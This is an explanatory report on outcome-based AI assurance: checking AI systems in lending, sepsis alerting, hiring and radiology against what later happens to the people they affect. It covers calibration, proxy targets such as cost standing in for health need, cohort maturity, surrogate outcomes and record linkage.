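# Outcome-based AI assurance: following model decisions through to loan, medical and hiring outcomes

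## What outcome-based assurance means and what it follows

Outcome-based AI assurance means judging an AI system by what later happens to the people it affects, as well as by its test scores and paperwork. A lender would check whether borrowers kept up their repayments, a hospital whether patients recovered, and an employer whether the people it hired stayed in the job. No standard goes by that name, but specialists in credit risk, clinical evaluation and employment testing do parts of this work under other names. Bank supervisors, for example, ask lenders in their guidance to compare a model's predictions with later results.

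AI assurance in the wider sense means gathering and judging evidence that an AI system works as claimed and is acceptable to use. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) similarly defines it as ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness" of AI systems. A developer can assess its own system, a deployer (the organisation that uses the system on people) can assess what it has bought, or either can pay an outside firm to do the assessment. The department put the British market for these services at more than 524 companies and about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024.

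In this report, the model output is what the model produces, such as a score, a ranking or an alert. The decision is what the organisation does to a person, such as refusing a loan or starting a treatment. The outcome is what happens to that person afterwards. Writers on AI auditing often call the model output an outcome, which can make it sound as if an audit covered what happened to patients or borrowers when it covered only what the model produced.

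Suppose a hospital buys a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Evidence about process comes from documents and interviews that show who approved the purchase, who reviewed the seller's claims, and who is responsible for watching the alerts. Evidence about performance, usually a test score, comes from comparing the model's output with actual cases of sepsis. Evidence about outcomes shows whether patients got antibiotics sooner, whether fewer of them died, and how many had treatment they did not need.

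Good evidence of one kind is a poor guide to the others. In *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that greater predictive accuracy rarely leads straightforwardly to better outcomes for people, and that there is only slim or inconsistent evidence that deployed systems improve social outcomes. For example, some sites recorded significantly higher graduation rates after adopting software that flags pupils at risk of dropping out, while other districts saw weak effects or none.

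### What a test score measures

The Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical-records company Epic Systems, is a good place to see what performance evidence contains, because several hospitals have published detailed checks of it. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied its second version at three hospitals in the Boston area between August and October 2024. Every 15 minutes the model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100. It ran silently, so no clinician saw the scores, and the researchers counted any score of 25 or more as an alert. Their percentages give roughly these counts:

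| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 650 | 3,830 | 4,480 |
| No alert in time | 399 | 27,070 | 27,470 |
| Total | 1,049 | 30,900 | 31,950 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the model catches: 650 of 1,049, or 62%. Precision is the share of alerts that are right: 650 of about 4,480, or 14.5%, which is about six false alerts for every true one. Precision is this low even though the model raised no alert for 87.6% of the patients without sepsis. Only 3.3% of stays involved sepsis, so the 12.4% of patients without sepsis who triggered an alert far outnumbered the 62% of patients with sepsis who did. Sensitivity and precision need to be read together, because lowering the cut-off would catch more cases but also produce more false alerts.

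Sepsis cases that nobody recognised are in the table's "no sepsis" column, because the researchers counted a stay as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics.

Calibration is a separate property, the agreement between predicted and observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the people it gives a 10% risk go on to have the event. The Epic score is not a probability, so a score of 25 does not mean a 25% chance of sepsis. The meaning of a given score also varies between health systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own past patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. With cut-offs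 set this way, precision ranged from 13% to 26% across the four systems.

In lending, poor calibration costs people money directly, because lenders set interest rates by predicted risk. If a model predicted twice the true risk for every applicant, it would still rank them correctly, but a lender that trusted it would overcharge them all. The most widely quoted test score, the AUC (area under the curve), would not reveal the problem because it depends only on ranking. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person who has the event above a randomly chosen person who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect ranking.

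Even the AUC depends on the unit of counting. Tuttle and colleagues got 0.86 when they scored each hospital stay once. They then evaluated the model hour by hour on the same patients, using the highest score from the past two hours to predict whether sepsis would follow in the next eight. The AUC fell to 0.62 and precision to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Scoring once per stay overstates the model's performance for at least two reasons. It ignores false alerts that come long before a patient falls ill, and patients who never get sepsis have short stays, which leave fewer hours for a false alert. The hourly figures are closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience, though they also depend on the researchers' choice of time windows.

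### The chain from input to the person

Raji and colleagues use a few symbols to describe how a model affects an outcome. X is what the organisation knows about a person. The model estimates R(X) = E[Y | X], the expected outcome Y for someone with that data. The organisation then sorts people, often by labelling them high-risk if R(X) exceeds a threshold t. Someone makes a decision D, which affects Y. The important claim is that R affects Y only through D. For example, telling a doctor that a patient's risk is 80% has no effect on the patient unless the doctor acts differently as a result.

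Outcome-based assurance can follow a case through six steps: input, model output, decision, action, outcome and the person's own experience. Decision and action are separate steps because organisations do not always carry out what they decide. Experience is included because a result recorded as good may not have felt good to the person.

For example, a woman applies for a car loan. The lender's model takes as input her credit history, including a score the lender buys from a credit bureau, and estimates her chance of default within two years. The lender approves her at a certain rate and pays out the loan, and she either repays it or does not.

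Equifax, one of the largest US credit bureaus, had a fault at the input step. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2025) found in its consent order with the company that Equifax had sent lenders inaccurate credit scores because of a coding error. The CFPB traced the error to "test code" on a live server that ran a scoring model. National Mortgage News reported in *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* that some scoring models used a fixed date instead of the current date for about three weeks in 2022. A lender's model could have worked as well as it did when the lender validated it and still have mispriced a loan because the credit score it received was inaccurate.

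After the model produces a score, the lender can still move its approval threshold or add two percentage points to every rate without changing the model. The loan money can also arrive after the seller has sold the car to someone else. If the lender rejects an applicant, there is no repayment to observe, so the model's mistakes about people like her stay hidden. If it approves her, nothing in the rate she gets shows whether the score behind it was wrong. Equifax offered to reimburse lenders that corrected their rates, so borrowers' refunds depended on the lenders. When the Pennsylvania Attorney General announced a settlement in *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports*, the office could only say it hoped more lenders and insurers would pay people back.

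The sepsis alert can fail at more points. Its input includes a blood count, and Epic advises hospitals to disregard first-hour scores for patients who have no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that first hour without a blood count. As a result, the accuracy figures exclude 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan.

The model's output reaches staff as an alert, and many hospitals let staff mute repeats. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the hourly AUC dropped from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance, even though the model was unchanged. They think this is probably because patients who will develop sepsis often set off an early alert, and the mute then covers the hours when a warning would matter most. Wong and colleagues recommend muting because it substantially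 reduces the number of alerts. Both groups are probably right, so a hospital has to decide how many late warnings it will accept in exchange for fewer interruptions.

Someone then has to act on the model's alert. In the *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians rarely found sepsis alerts accurate or informative. But Wong and colleagues report that when the model's alert was correct, it came before the clinicians' first relevant order by a median of 1.4 hours at Emory and 7.1 hours at Michigan. An hour's warning helps only if a nurse is free to use it, and after many false alarms the nurse may have stopped looking at the alerts.

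The treatment also has to work. Raji and colleagues borrow the example of an umbrella, which reliably keeps off rain, so a forecast is enough to decide whether to carry one. Medical treatments are seldom that certain, and the patients at highest risk may not be the ones whom earlier treatment helps most. So Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, a letter from an emergency physician, would judge alerts by whether they speed up appropriate antibiotics without adding to overtreatment or inequity. The letter cites a pooled analysis of 22 studies in which sepsis alert systems were associated with about a fifth lower mortality. That is encouraging for alerts as a class, but it is only an association, and the systems varied widely. Wong and colleagues did not design their own study to measure any effect on deaths. Recorded outcomes can also leave out what a patient went through. Someone who spent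 a night having blood drawn because of a false alert is recorded as "no sepsis", which counts as a good outcome.

Hiring follows the same chain, as an invented example shows. A warehouse company has 400 applicants for ten posts and a model that predicts which of them its recruiters would shortlist. The software that reads CVs misses a two-year job on one with an unusual layout. The recruiter has time to open only thirty applications, so the applicant ranked thirty-first is rejected. The next month, the recruiter has an assistant and opens sixty, so an applicant with the same score gets an interview. The rejected applicant doesn't know that the cut-off depended on staffing. One interview invitation goes to a spam folder. Of the ten people hired, four leave within three months because the last bus goes before the late shift ends. The model's accuracy, measured against recruiters' choices, is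 unchanged throughout.

Published evidence tends to cover one part of such a chain. Raji and colleagues give an example from New York City's courts, where a risk tool informs decisions about releasing defendants before trial. The city publishes much about how well the tool predicts, but not how release decisions change with the score. Separate research estimates how detention affects defendants, but has no data on the tool. Even if both are sound, together they do not show whether the tool helped anyone.

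### What current frameworks examine

The most recent official survey of the difficulties is NIST AI 800-4, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For this report, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts as well as federal staff, and on 87 papers. They sorted the material into six categories of monitoring:

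- functionality (whether the system still works as intended)
- operations (whether the service stays up)
- human factors (how people and the system interact)
- security
- compliance
- large-scale impacts

Several of the gaps they list are in areas where outcome-based assurance most needs help. One is ground truth, the confirmed answer used to check a model's output. After deployment, it often arrives late, is expensive to obtain or never arrives. For example, a lender that predicts two-year default has to wait two years to check its predictions. Another gap is long-term tracking, which requires extra logging and longer observation. A third is the lack of agreed measures of benefit to people. Workshop participants were still asking "how to define impact?" and how to tell whether some groups suffer more harm than others.

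The report uses workshop notes and the literature to describe what practitioners find hard, and it gives no estimate of how common each failing is. Rao and colleagues deliberately limit its scope to an AI system "and immediate interacting components", mainly with generative AI in mind, and leave out wider social and economic indicators. Functionality monitoring would include a borrower's default as a label for checking the model. There is no obvious place for the default as an event in the borrower's life, because the large-scale category is about wide effects on "human flourishing".

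In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish assurance from an audit. They use "audit" to mean a review of what a system produced, mostly to find faults. Assurance also examines how people built the system, continues throughout its life and aims at improvement. An outside assessor works out who is responsible for what, interviews everyone from executives to affected people, collects data, code and documents, and fills in a grid. The assessor gives each item in the grid one mark for process and one for outcomes, on four levels from "lagging" to "industry-leading". These marks determine a rating from 1 to 4 for each stage of the system's life, and the whole system takes the rating of its worst stage. This strict rule is sensible because it prevents good documentation from making up for a lack of monitoring.

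The framework marks outcomes separately, but by "outcomes" it mostly means whatever each stage of the project produced. The outcome mark for monitoring depends on whether a monitoring system exists and people use it, so a lender could earn the top outcome mark for monitoring while its borrowers defaulted in growing numbers. The framework is still partly outcome-based assurance, because it has items for impact assessment and requires regular interviews with affected people for full marks in monitoring.

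Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems. At a large private firm, they interviewed four people about a tool for tagging business documents that the firm had already shut down. The interviews revealed a clear failure of process. Leaders had wanted to show they were doing something with AI, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At a public agency, they interviewed seven people about a tool for allocating housing assistance that was still being tested. One of its intended users wanted to know what the model ultimately did for people but had no way to find out.

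The researchers collected no data on outcomes in either trial, even by their own broad definition, and they spoke to nobody from the affected communities. They acknowledge the missing data and note that outsiders often cannot get it unless the law requires access. Under their rules, a stage gets the lowest rating, "inadequate access", when the assessor cannot see enough to mark an item. Applied strictly, that rule would put many working systems at the bottom of the scale. The trials are fair evidence that structured interviews reveal organisational problems. Whether the framework leads to better results for anyone is untested, and one of the six experts the team consulted could not imagine any past employer submitting to it.

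Both groups of researchers want findings to flow back into the system. This is usually called a "feedback loop", but the literature uses that term in two senses. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, 2023) uses it for systems whose decisions shape the data they later learn from. For example, police who keep returning to one neighbourhood record more crime there whatever the true rate, and then return because of those records. Such loops can entrench a bias or, in some cases, reduce it. Rao and colleagues use the term for reporting from monitoring back to the people who design and test the system. From here on, this report uses the second sense but more strictly, counting a feedback loop only when evidence of harm reaches people who can change the system and they change it.

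## Which outcome to measure, and how long to wait for it

An organisation can find only the harms that show up in the outcome it records. A lender that records only defaults, for example, will not notice when a borrower skips meals to keep paying. The choice of outcome also determines how long the organisation must wait, and the outcomes that matter most to people often take the longest to appear. Many organisations therefore use a proxy outcome, a measurable stand-in for the one that matters, such as using health spending to estimate health need.

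### Whose interest each outcome serves

| Outcome | Whose interest it mostly serves | Usual wait | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on the loan | Lender | Life of the loan | Whether the borrower could afford the interest and fees |
| Default | Lender, partly borrower | A year or more | Borrowers who repay by borrowing elsewhere |
| Borrower's later finances | Borrower | Years | The lender's own losses |
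| Correct diagnosis | Clinician, tool's developer | Hours to months | Whether anyone acted on it |
| Treatment given | Hospital | Hours to days | Whether the patient needed it |
| Death | Patient | Days to years | Pain and disability among survivors |
| Patient's own report | Patient | Weeks to years | Patients who died or did not reply |
| Interview | Recruiter | Days | Whether the applicant could do the job |
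| Offer | Applicant and recruiter | Weeks | Whether the job suited the person |
| Job performance | Employer | Months | Bias in supervisors' ratings |
| Staying in the job | Employer and worker | Months to years | People who stay for lack of another offer |

The same loan can count as bad by one of these measures and good by another. Suppose someone borrows $10,000 over three years at 24% a year, with monthly payments of about $392. If they stop paying after 30 months, they have defaulted, but the lender has already collected about $11,770. Another borrower makes every payment by running up credit card debt. That loan counts as good by both profit and default, and only data on the borrower's later finances would reveal the new debt. Lenders have had little commercial reason to look for it, though the UK's financial regulator has reviewed how firms monitor their customers' outcomes.

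In medicine, the measures closest to the model are the easiest to collect but the least informative about the patient. *AI Monitoring*, from IHI, a US non-profit that works on health-care quality, describes a model for predicting heart-failure readmissions that passed the usual AUC threshold even though most of its high-risk flags were wrong. IHI wants hospitals to check separately whether readmissions and deaths fell. Trials have found better clinical decisions without clearly better outcomes for patients.

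Employers are also tempted to use the most readily available measure. The warehouse company described earlier checked its model only against recruiters' choices, which could not show that new staff were leaving because of the last bus.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost in place of need

A well-documented case of a badly chosen outcome comes from US care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to find suitable patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm with rare access to its inputs, its scores and data on what later happened to the patients.

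They took 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients enrolled at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. A score above the 97th percentile qualified a patient for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The researchers linked the scores to diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs and insurance costs. They then asked whether Black and white patients with the same score R had the same average outcome Y:

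E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

An assurance team that checked the algorithm's predictions only against cost would have approved it. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, average costs were similar, at $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But the algorithm failed when the outcome was health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for white patients. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

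The developer trained the algorithm to predict medical spending, without using race as an input. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost, on average, $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers suggest other possible causes, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Because Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients, even an accurate forecast of cost would understate their need.

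To test the effect of the target itself, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same inputs, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

| Target of the model | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
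| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, while the models' overall performance changed much less. The larger rise reported in the paper's abstract, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation. In it, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation measures the size of the gap, and no model they trained closed it that far.

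Doctors had a say in who enrolled, so they could have corrected for the scores, but they did so only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores.

The count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy. A condition counts only once a doctor has diagnosed it, so people who see doctors less may look healthier than they are. The laboratory results strengthen the finding because they measure severity directly, at least for patients who had the tests. Neither cost nor illness shows who would gain most from the programme, and health systems assume it is the patients with the greatest needs.

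The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build broader health measures into a future version.

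Within days of publication, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum business sold the product, Impact Pro. They told the company either to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it, FOX 5 NY reported in *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. The company defended its product, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). In July 2024 the state's financial regulator issued broader guidance requiring insurers to assess outside data and AI systems for unfair discrimination before using them (Newsday, *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*). The guidance covers underwriting and pricing, not choosing patients for extra care.

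Cost remains a common target. *Improving Risk Stratification Using AI and Social Determinants of Health* (2022) tested a new model on 61,850 people in a plan under Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, and judged it by how well it identified those with the highest future spending. An industry article in HIT Consultant recommends projected cost as a "practical proxy for clinical severity". Payers have good reason to predict cost when forecasting their budgets, but using the same forecast to decide who is sick enough for help causes problems.

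*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents AEquity, a method for catching a bad target early by comparing how easily a model can learn each candidate outcome for different groups. Its developers tested it on the choice between total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. They report that a sample of only 1,024 patients, 3% of the data, was enough to pick the least biased of the three. However, they already knew the answer in this case, and the method can compare only outcomes that somebody has recorded.

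Giving a model more data does not fix a badly chosen target. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that an extra input can improve predictions of a proxy while worsening predictions of the true outcome. When the prediction changes linearly with the new input, this happens if, among people with the same values for the other inputs, the new input's correlations with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs.

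Their main example is arrest as a proxy for crime, but the same reasoning can apply to health spending. Suppose two patients had the same medical bills last year, but one lives two hours from the nearest clinic. She probably had to be sicker to run up the same bills, and she will probably spend less next year. Adding distance to the model would then make the cost forecast more accurate but move her down the list for help. If a proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random error, extra inputs generally still help. So when a vendor announces a more accurate version, the buyer needs to ask which outcome the vendor used to measure accuracy.

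### Why recent loans look too good

Even a well-chosen outcome misleads if the organisation looks too soon. A three-year loan reveals its final result after three years. Until then, a loan that will default in month 30 looks the same as one that the borrower will repay in full. In this invented example, a lender makes 1,000 three-year loans every January and counts the defaults in January 2026:

| Loans made in | Defaults by month 12 | Defaults by month 24 | Defaults by month 36 | Default rate so far |
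|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 20 | 50 | 70 | 7.0% |
| January 2024 | 26 | 64 | Not yet known | 6.4% |
| January 2025 | 33 | Not yet known | Not yet known | 3.3% |

The newest loans look safest in the last column because they have had only one year in which to default. At month 12, the default rates of the three cohorts (groups of loans made at the same time) were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%, from oldest to newest, so the loans are getting worse. Only the 2023 cohort is mature, meaning the lender has followed every loan in it for the full term.

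The lender can roughly forecast defaults for the other cohorts. Defaults in the 2023 cohort grew 3.5-fold between month 12 and month 36. If the 2025 cohort follows the same pattern, its 33 defaults will become about 115, or 11.5%, by month 36. The forecast depends on defaults arriving at the same pace as before. A new model might be good at rejecting applicants who would default early but poor at spotting those who would default after two years. The first-year figures would then look excellent, and the forecast would be too low.

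Growth makes the problem worse. The default rate across all 3,000 loans is 5.6% so far. If the lender had made 3,000 loans in January 2025 instead of 1,000, and the same 3.3% had defaulted in the first year, the overall rate would be only 4.7%, even though the extra loans were among its worst.

Hospitals and employers can also measure outcomes too soon. A patient who went home yesterday has had one day in which to be readmitted, so a 30-day readmission rate should include only patients who left at least 30 days ago. An employer that counts how many of this year's recruits are still employed will include people who started last week. It should instead check whether each recruit is still employed six months after starting.

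Waiting also risks leaving the lender with outdated evidence. By January 2026, it may have replaced the model that approved its 2023 loans. Its most reliable evidence would then be about a model it no longer uses, and it would have almost no outcome data on the newer model assessing current applicants.

### Early stand-ins for late outcomes

A surrogate outcome is an early result used in place of a later one. A lender might measure missed payments in the first six months instead of default, a hospital might measure time to antibiotics instead of survival from sepsis, and an employer might measure 90-day retention instead of one-year retention.

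A surrogate has to do more than predict the later outcome. The statistician Ross Prentice set out a strict condition for medical trials in 1989, and it carries over to AI systems. Let A be whether the organisation uses the system, S the surrogate and Y the true outcome. Alongside a real link between S and Y, the condition requires that

P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

Among people with the same surrogate result, the true outcome must be equally likely with and without the system. This condition fails if the system affects the true outcome other than through the surrogate, or if it changes what a given surrogate result indicates about the true outcome.

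Suppose 100 of a lender's 1,000 past borrowers missed a payment in the first six months, and 50 of those defaulted. Of the other 900, 20 defaulted, for a total of 70. The lender then uses a model to identify struggling applicants and offer them a payment holiday for the first six months. Early missed payments fall from 100 to 40, and the lender applies the old rates to predict about 41 defaults. But if the holiday only postpones borrowers' payment difficulties, there will still be 70. In that case, early missed payments were a good surrogate for default before the holiday was introduced, but not afterwards.

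Doctors once gave certain drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients with these irregular beats were more likely to die. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the late 1980s, patients who took the drugs died more often than those who took a placebo. A sepsis alert might bring antibiotics forward by an hour on average and still save few lives, if most of the gain goes to patients who would have recovered anyway or who never had sepsis.

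An organisation can test a surrogate by comparing its predictions with what happened in mature cohorts. It should do this separately for each group, because a link that holds on average can fail for some groups, as the link between spending and illness did for Black patients. It should also repeat the test after any large change in policy. A surrogate that passes is useful as an early warning of problems, but it is weaker evidence that a system works, so the organisation should still check the true outcome when it arrives.

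### Labels that a language model takes from radiology reports

Sometimes the obstacle is the work of finding the right answer for thousands of cases. To check an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans, a hospital needs each scan labelled as bleed or no bleed. The radiologist's written report usually has the answer. In the interviews for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, manually comparing AI results with these reports was a fairly common way to check a tool.

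The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2024) launched a registry, Assess-AI, that automates this comparison. Hospitals submit their AI tool's results and the radiologists' reports, with identifying details removed. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a language model answers a question about each report, such as whether the radiologist reported a bleed inside the skull. ACR calls the answers "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked them. Each hospital can see how often its tool agrees with the reports and compare itself with others. The registry covers tools that detect brain bleeds, collapsed lungs and neck fractures, among others, according to DI Europe's *ACR Approves First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026). Only four health systems were fully live when Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* appeared.

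Coombs and colleagues described the registry's design in a 2026 paper. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, treats the registry as an example of "closed-loop assurance" because staff at each hospital can examine disagreements and feed their findings back into the monitoring. That feedback does not guarantee that anyone changes the AI tool. The registry also measures agreement with the radiologist's report rather than patient outcomes, so if the tool and the radiologist both miss a small bleed, it records a correct negative.

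The language model adds errors of its own. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar method on 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals, all processed by a commercial bleed detector. Nine language models read the summary section of each scan's report. Two radiologists then reviewed 1,726 of the reports and found 236 (14%) too vague or incomplete to classify. If a summary contains only the words "no change", for example, a reader cannot tell whether there was a bleed. The models' instructions also did not exclude injuries outside the skull, so the models often labelled scalp swelling as a brain bleed.

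The radiologists mainly reviewed cases where the detector and the language models disagreed, so the 14% is not an error rate for reports in general. An earlier study that Flanders and colleagues cite reviewed 200 randomly chosen scans that a detector had marked positive. It found no ambiguous reports and only one bleed that the language model had missed. Hard cases probably account for much of the difference.

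The choice of language model also changed the detector's apparent quality. Flanders and colleagues measured agreement with a coefficient that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a match no better than chance. On the same scans, the detector scored 0.571 against the majority view of all nine models and 0.522 against GPT-4o alone. A hospital that switched language models could mistake the resulting change in score for a change in the detector.

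Labels can be accurate overall and still distort the result. In *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025), GPT-4o extracted 98.6% of labels correctly from reports on arm X-rays. The danger lies in rare conditions, as Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation*, showed by simulation. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and a perfect detector finds them all. The language model also labels all 1,000 correctly, but it wrongly labels 10% of the 9,000 healthy patients as ill. That makes 1,900 positive labels, of which the detector flagged only 1,000, so its sensitivity appears to be 53%. (The paper's abstract pairs that figure with a 5% error rate, but the results section and the arithmetic both give 10%.)

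For a perfect detector and a language model that misses no true cases, the apparent sensitivity is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of patients with the disease and f is the share of healthy patients whom the language model wrongly labels as ill. About 5% of the head scans in the study by Flanders and colleagues were positive. At that rate, an f of only 1.4% would make a perfect detector appear to miss about a fifth of bleeds.

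Another bias could make the detector look better than it is, the opposite of the first bias's effect. The radiologists in that study could see the detector's result before they wrote their reports. If it swayed some of them, the reports would agree with the detector more often than independent readings would. The two biases may not cancel out. To estimate the language model's errors, a hospital can ask radiologists to check a random sample of its labels, including those that agree with the detector. To measure how much the detector influences the reports, the hospital needs some scans read by radiologists who have not seen the detector's result.

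## Linking a model's output to what later happened to the person

A lender that has chosen default as its outcome and waited two years for it still has to find out which score belonged to which borrower, because the scores are often in one computer system and the missed payments in another. To compare them, the lender needs a decision record (the stored account of one decision) and record linkage (matching that record to later data about the same person).

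### What a decision record has to contain

The example in this table is an invented car loan:

| Field | Example | What the lender cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Person and case identifiers | Customer 48213, second application | Match the decision to later payments |
| Inputs | Credit score of 640, income of $3,900 a month | Find everyone affected by a wrong input |
| Model and prompt version | Risk model 4.2, no prompt | Tell which version made the mistakes |
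| Output | 8% risk of default | Compare predicted and observed defaults |
| Threshold | Approve below 10% | Separate a change of policy from a change in the model |
| Human override | Loan officer cut the loan by $2,000 | Check whether staff improve on the model |
| Final decision | $14,000 at 11% a year | Know what the borrower was offered |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 10:42 | Know when to start counting the two years |

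The Equifax coding error shows why it matters to save the inputs and time of each decision. Without both, a lender could not tell which loans it had priced with an Equifax score during the three weeks when some scores were wrong.

The record must contain the inputs the model received when it produced the output. If a lender looks up a borrower's income two years later, it may find a newer figure, which the loan itself may have affected. For a sepsis alert, the record should also show whether the alert reached anyone's screen, because many hospitals mute repeat alerts. An organisation needs records for the people it accepted and for those it turned down, even though it may never learn what happened to the second group.

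A language model can give a different answer when someone rewords the prompt (the instructions it receives) or attaches different documents. Rao and colleagues point out that the output can vary even when the input is identical, so an organisation that did not save the output cannot reliably recreate it by running the case again. One participant in their workshops asked, "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?", and without the saved output there often isn't.

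Employers' systems don't record some uses of AI. Rao and colleagues describe staff who have an approved AI tool but still use a personal account for certain questions. If a recruiter pastes a CV into a personal chatbot, the employer's records will show an ordinary human decision.

### Exact and probabilistic matching

Matching is easiest when the same identifying number appears in both datasets. A lender can put one account number on the application and on every payment, then join the records by exact matching. A hospital can do the same with patient numbers, as long as the patient returns to that hospital.

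Separate organisations often have no shared ID number for a person, or the law restricts its use. They then have to match records by name, birth date and address, which can contain typing errors or change over time. Probabilistic matching allows for this by scoring how strongly each agreement or disagreement counts for or against two records belonging to the same person. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the standard version in 1969.

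For each field, the method uses two probabilities. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when two records belong to the same person. The second, u, is the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people. If the field agrees, the pair gains log₂(m/u) points. If it disagrees, the pair gains log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally a negative number. The total is the match weight. With some invented but plausible probabilities, the points are:

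| Field | m | u | Points if it agrees | Points if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 0.90 | 0.01 | +6.5 | −3.3 |
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.005 | +7.6 | −4.3 |
| Date of birth | 0.98 | 0.0001 | +13.3 | −5.6 |
| Postcode | 0.80 | 0.001 | +9.6 | −2.3 |

A shared birth date counts for most because strangers rarely have one. A different postcode counts for little because people move.

Each extra point of weight doubles the odds that the two records belong to the same person. Suppose a lender is looking for one borrower in a file of a million people. Before it compares anything, the odds that a given record is hers are about one in a million, or roughly 2⁻²⁰, so a weight of 20 makes them about even. If all four fields agree, the weight is 37.0 and the match is close to certain. If she has moved, the weight is 25.0 and the odds are about 34 to 1 in favour. If she has also changed her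 surname, the weight falls to 13.1 and the odds are more than 100 to 1 against.

Fellegi and Sunter used two cut-offs. The computer links every pair scoring above the upper one and rejects every pair scoring below the lower one, and a clerk examines the pairs in between. They proved that, for any chosen rates of false links and missed links, this rule leaves the clerk the fewest pairs to examine.

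The proof applies to match weights calculated from the right probabilities. Adding up the points also assumes that the fields agree or disagree independently, which isn't true within families. If the borrower has a twin who still lives at her old address, the twin's record differs only in first name and scores 27.2, while the borrower's own record scores 25.0 after she moves.

Exact matching on the same four fields would avoid matching the twin but miss many more people. With these probabilities, all four fields agree for only 67% of true matches, so the lender would miss a third of its borrowers, including everyone who had moved to a new postcode.

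### How failed matches hide harm

People who move are harder to match, and harm is one of the reasons people move. A borrower may lose a home after defaulting, and a patient may change hospitals after a bad experience. Suppose an organisation makes 10,000 decisions and 5% of them lead to harm. It manages to link 90% of the unharmed people to their later data but only 60% of the harmed ones:

| | Harmed | Not harmed | Total | Harm rate |
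|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 300 | 8,550 | 8,850 | 3.4% |
| Not linked | 200 | 950 | 1,150 | 17.4% |
| Everyone | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 | 5.0% |

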